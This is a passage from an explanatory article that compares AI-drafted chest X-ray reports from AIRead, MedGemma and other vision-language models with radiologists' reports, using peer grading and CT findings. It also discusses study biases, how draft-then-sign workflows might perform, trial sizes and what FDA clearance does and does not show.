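Three thoracic radiologists then graded these reports and the original radiologist's report against the X-ray. They saw the six reports in random order and weren't told who or what had written them. They graded errors with RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's scale for checking colleagues' work. Its most serious category is a clinically significant miss that the grader considers unacceptable. The three graders gave each source 1,434 ratings in total.

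| Source of report | Unacceptable significant miss | Any significant miss | Acceptable with at most minor edits | Acceptable as written | Unsupported information | Clearly written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 30.3% | 74.3% | 43.5% | 0.1% | 78.1% |
| AIRead | 5.3% | 20.3% | 84.5% | 58.2% | 0.3% | 82.9% |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 27.9% | 71.4% | 42.9% | 5.4% | 69.7% |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 36.8% | 65.6% | 37.3% | 17.4% | 78.4% |
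| MedVersa | 25.9% | 38.4% | 63.7% | 39.7% | 12.3% | 88.4% |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 57.1% | 41.1% | 25.3% | 11.0% | 88.0% |

AIRead's reports had fewer serious misses than the radiologists' and were acceptable more often. MedGemma came close to the radiologists on both measures, and the other three were clearly worse. The rate of unacceptable misses varied eightfold between models of the same kind on the same films, so VLMs differ too much for any general statement about their safety.

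Clear writing did not indicate accuracy. Graders considered 88% of Lingshu's reports clearly written, but found an unacceptable miss in 43%. Although Lingshu was the least accurate model, a doctor who judged reports by their style would trust it more than the radiologists.

Lim and colleagues define hallucination as "unsupported information", and they count only statements that no one could derive from a single frontal film. Examples are comparisons with an earlier film and references to the patient's history, which models pick up from ordinary reports. An invented pneumothorax wouldn't count, because a frontal film could show one. AIRead's hallucination rate of 0.3% therefore doesn't mean that it almost never reported findings that weren't there.

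### The same reports checked against CT

The CT scans provide a reference that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the X-ray. Software extracted the findings from each report, and a radiologist reviewed the CT scans for the same findings. Of the 478 patients, 202 had an effusion, 257 had a lung opacity (here, consolidation or a fainter haze), and 9 had a pneumothorax.

| Source of report | Effusion: sensitivity | Effusion: specificity | Lung opacity: sensitivity | Lung opacity: specificity | Pneumothoraces found, out of 9 |
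|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 43.1% | 97.5% | 60.7% | 85.1% | 7 |
| AIRead | 68.3% | 92.0% | 77.8% | 70.6% | 7 |
| MedGemma | 71.8% | 75.0% | 76.7% | 47.5% | 2 |
| MAIRA-2 | 43.6% | 91.3% | 51.4% | 82.8% | 5 |
| MedVersa | 48.0% | 97.1% | 39.3% | 86.9% | 4 |
| Lingshu | 21.3% | 90.2% | 16.3% | 89.1% | 0 |

AIRead's lead over the radiologists varies by finding. For effusion, it was better overall, with 51 more correct detections but also 15 more false alarms. For lung opacity, it made 44 more correct detections but raised 32 more false alarms, and its balanced accuracy was 74% against the radiologists' 73%. It reported opacities more often but was hardly better at identifying which patients had one. For pneumothorax, the two were equal, though nine cases are too few to compare them properly.

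MedGemma reported an opacity in more than half of the patients who had none on CT. Its reports had a median length of 275 words and often listed several possible explanations for a shadow, which gave the software more findings to extract. In one case, it suggested a mass, infection, fluid or consolidation where a large pneumothorax had partly collapsed the lung. MedGemma had scored higher than three radiology residents on ReXVQA, but that test's four-option questions require a single choice, so they can't show whether a model tends to list too many possibilities.

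Neither the models nor the radiologists reported any of the ten cases of miliary nodules, which are tiny spots scattered through the lungs. The radiologists and four of the models also missed all 59 pericardial effusions (fluid around the heart), while MedGemma found three. CT can show abnormalities that a chest X-ray doesn't, so not all of these misses are reading errors.

### How far to trust the lead over radiologists

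The radiologists' results probably understate what they could see. Their reports had a median length of five words and mentioned only 16 of the 75 enlarged hearts, while AIRead mentioned 65. As trained readers, the radiologists probably saw many of the other 59 but left them out as irrelevant to a fever or a cough, and the software counted such omissions as misses.

Conditions at the hospital also affected the comparison. Residents wrote most of the reports until a national strike in early 2024, after which board-certified radiologists covered the emergency department on top of their usual work. The radiologists' reports had an unacceptable miss in 15.8% of ratings, compared with 13.3% for the residents'. Lim and colleagues add that some radiologists may have seen the CT scan before finishing the report, which would have made their results look better.

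The grading was also open to bias. The three graders co-wrote the study, which lists Soombit.ai among its author affiliations. They weren't told the source of each report, but they could probably guess it when one report had five words and another 275. AIRead's reports, with a median of ten words, were closest to the style the graders were used to. The CT results are less exposed to this bias, and they support AIRead's advantage more for effusion than for lung opacity.

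The patients were also unusual, because a doctor had ordered a CT scan for each of them. More than 40% had an effusion, and about 86% of AIRead's reports of effusion were correct. If only 5% of patients had one and the model's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, that share would fall to 31%.

Despite these limitations, the study is good evidence that a vision-language model can produce useful draft reports. Specialists preferred one model's reports on real emergency films to those their own hospital had used. The other four models were weaker, so a hospital would have to test the particular model it planned to buy.

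### From a draft to a signed report

In most proposals, a radiologist checks the model's draft before signing it. Lim and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, and its result can't be predicted from the quality of the draft alone. A good draft may help the radiologist notice something they would have missed, but they may also accept an error in a bad draft that they wouldn't have made themselves.

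The rates of unacceptable misses from the Seoul study show how wide the range could be. Suppose radiologists working alone make 139 such misses in 1,000 reports. In the best case, the signed report is right whenever either the draft or the radiologist would have been right. The figures for this case assume that the model and the radiologist make independent errors. In the worst case, the radiologist signs every draft without checking it.

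| Source of draft | Misses in 1,000 reports, best case | Misses in 1,000 reports, drafts signed unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| AIRead | 7 | 53 |
| MedGemma | 23 | 168 |
| Lingshu | 60 | 430 |

If the Seoul grades are accurate and apply elsewhere, even careless use of AIRead would reduce the number of misses. The outcome with the other two depends on how carefully the radiologist checks. The best case is too optimistic, because both the model and the radiologist are likely to miss a faint shadow.

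The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* cites two further evaluations, in which people judged drafts by an earlier model, Harrison.Rad 1. In a 2026 study with radiologists at Stanford, Mass General Brigham and Seoul National University Hospital, every reader chose Harrison.Rad 1's reports more often than any other model's, between 39% and 67% of the time. In the 2025 Healthcare AI Challenge, which Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology ran independently, participants considered 65.4% of its drafts clinically acceptable, compared with 79.6% of radiologists' reports.

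In the second evaluation, the humans did better than the model, the opposite of AIRead's result. The two evaluations used different models, films and graders, so their results don't conflict, but AIRead's lead can't yet be generalized to drafting software as a whole. Both evaluations judged the drafts themselves, so neither figure shows how accurate a radiologist's final report would be.

A direct test would randomly assign films to radiologists with or without a draft, then compare the signed reports with CT or a later diagnosis. It should also record how long each report took and how often radiologists kept an error from the draft. Such a trial would need about 1,100 films in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in serious misses from 13.9% to 10%. Serious errors are rarer in routine work, so a trial there would need more films. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take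 nearly 11,000 in each group. Most reader studies could not manage that many, but a large hospital could collect them during ordinary work.

Even if the signed reports improve, patients might not benefit. Finding more small opacities, for example, could lead to earlier treatment or to unnecessary CT scans. Lim and colleagues note that their study didn't measure patient outcomes.

The right comparison also depends on what would happen without the model. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* cites a 32% shortfall of consultant radiologists in the United Kingdom. When a film would otherwise wait days for a report, a draft with more errors than a radiologist's could still help if it moved urgent patients up the queue. The same draft might only add risk if a radiologist would read the film within the hour.

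### What clearance by the FDA requires

Regulators have begun to clear chest X-ray software built on foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. In *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, Hall (2026) reported in September that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared DeepHealth's Chest XRay, which helps doctors detect and locate abnormalities such as lung nodules, consolidation and pneumothorax. DeepHealth describes it as one of the first products of its kind to receive clearance.

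The FDA cleared it through the 510(k) process, which requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the US market. This means that the device has the same intended use and is as safe and effective. The process doesn't require passing a benchmark like RadRBench-CXR, and it generally doesn't require a trial showing that patients do better. Clearance is still stronger evidence than a benchmark score in one respect, because a regulator has reviewed a finished product for a stated use.

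The clearance is only for adjunctive assessment, in which the software supports a doctor's own reading of the film. It doesn't cover writing a report without a doctor, and it doesn't apply to other models built in a similar way. Hall gives no figures for sensitivity or specificity, so readers can't use the announcement to compare the product with AIRead or a radiologist.

Harrison.Rad 1.5, which did best on the simulated FRCR examinations, is not cleared for clinical use in any country. Its developers released it for research and say it should not be used to guide patient care.
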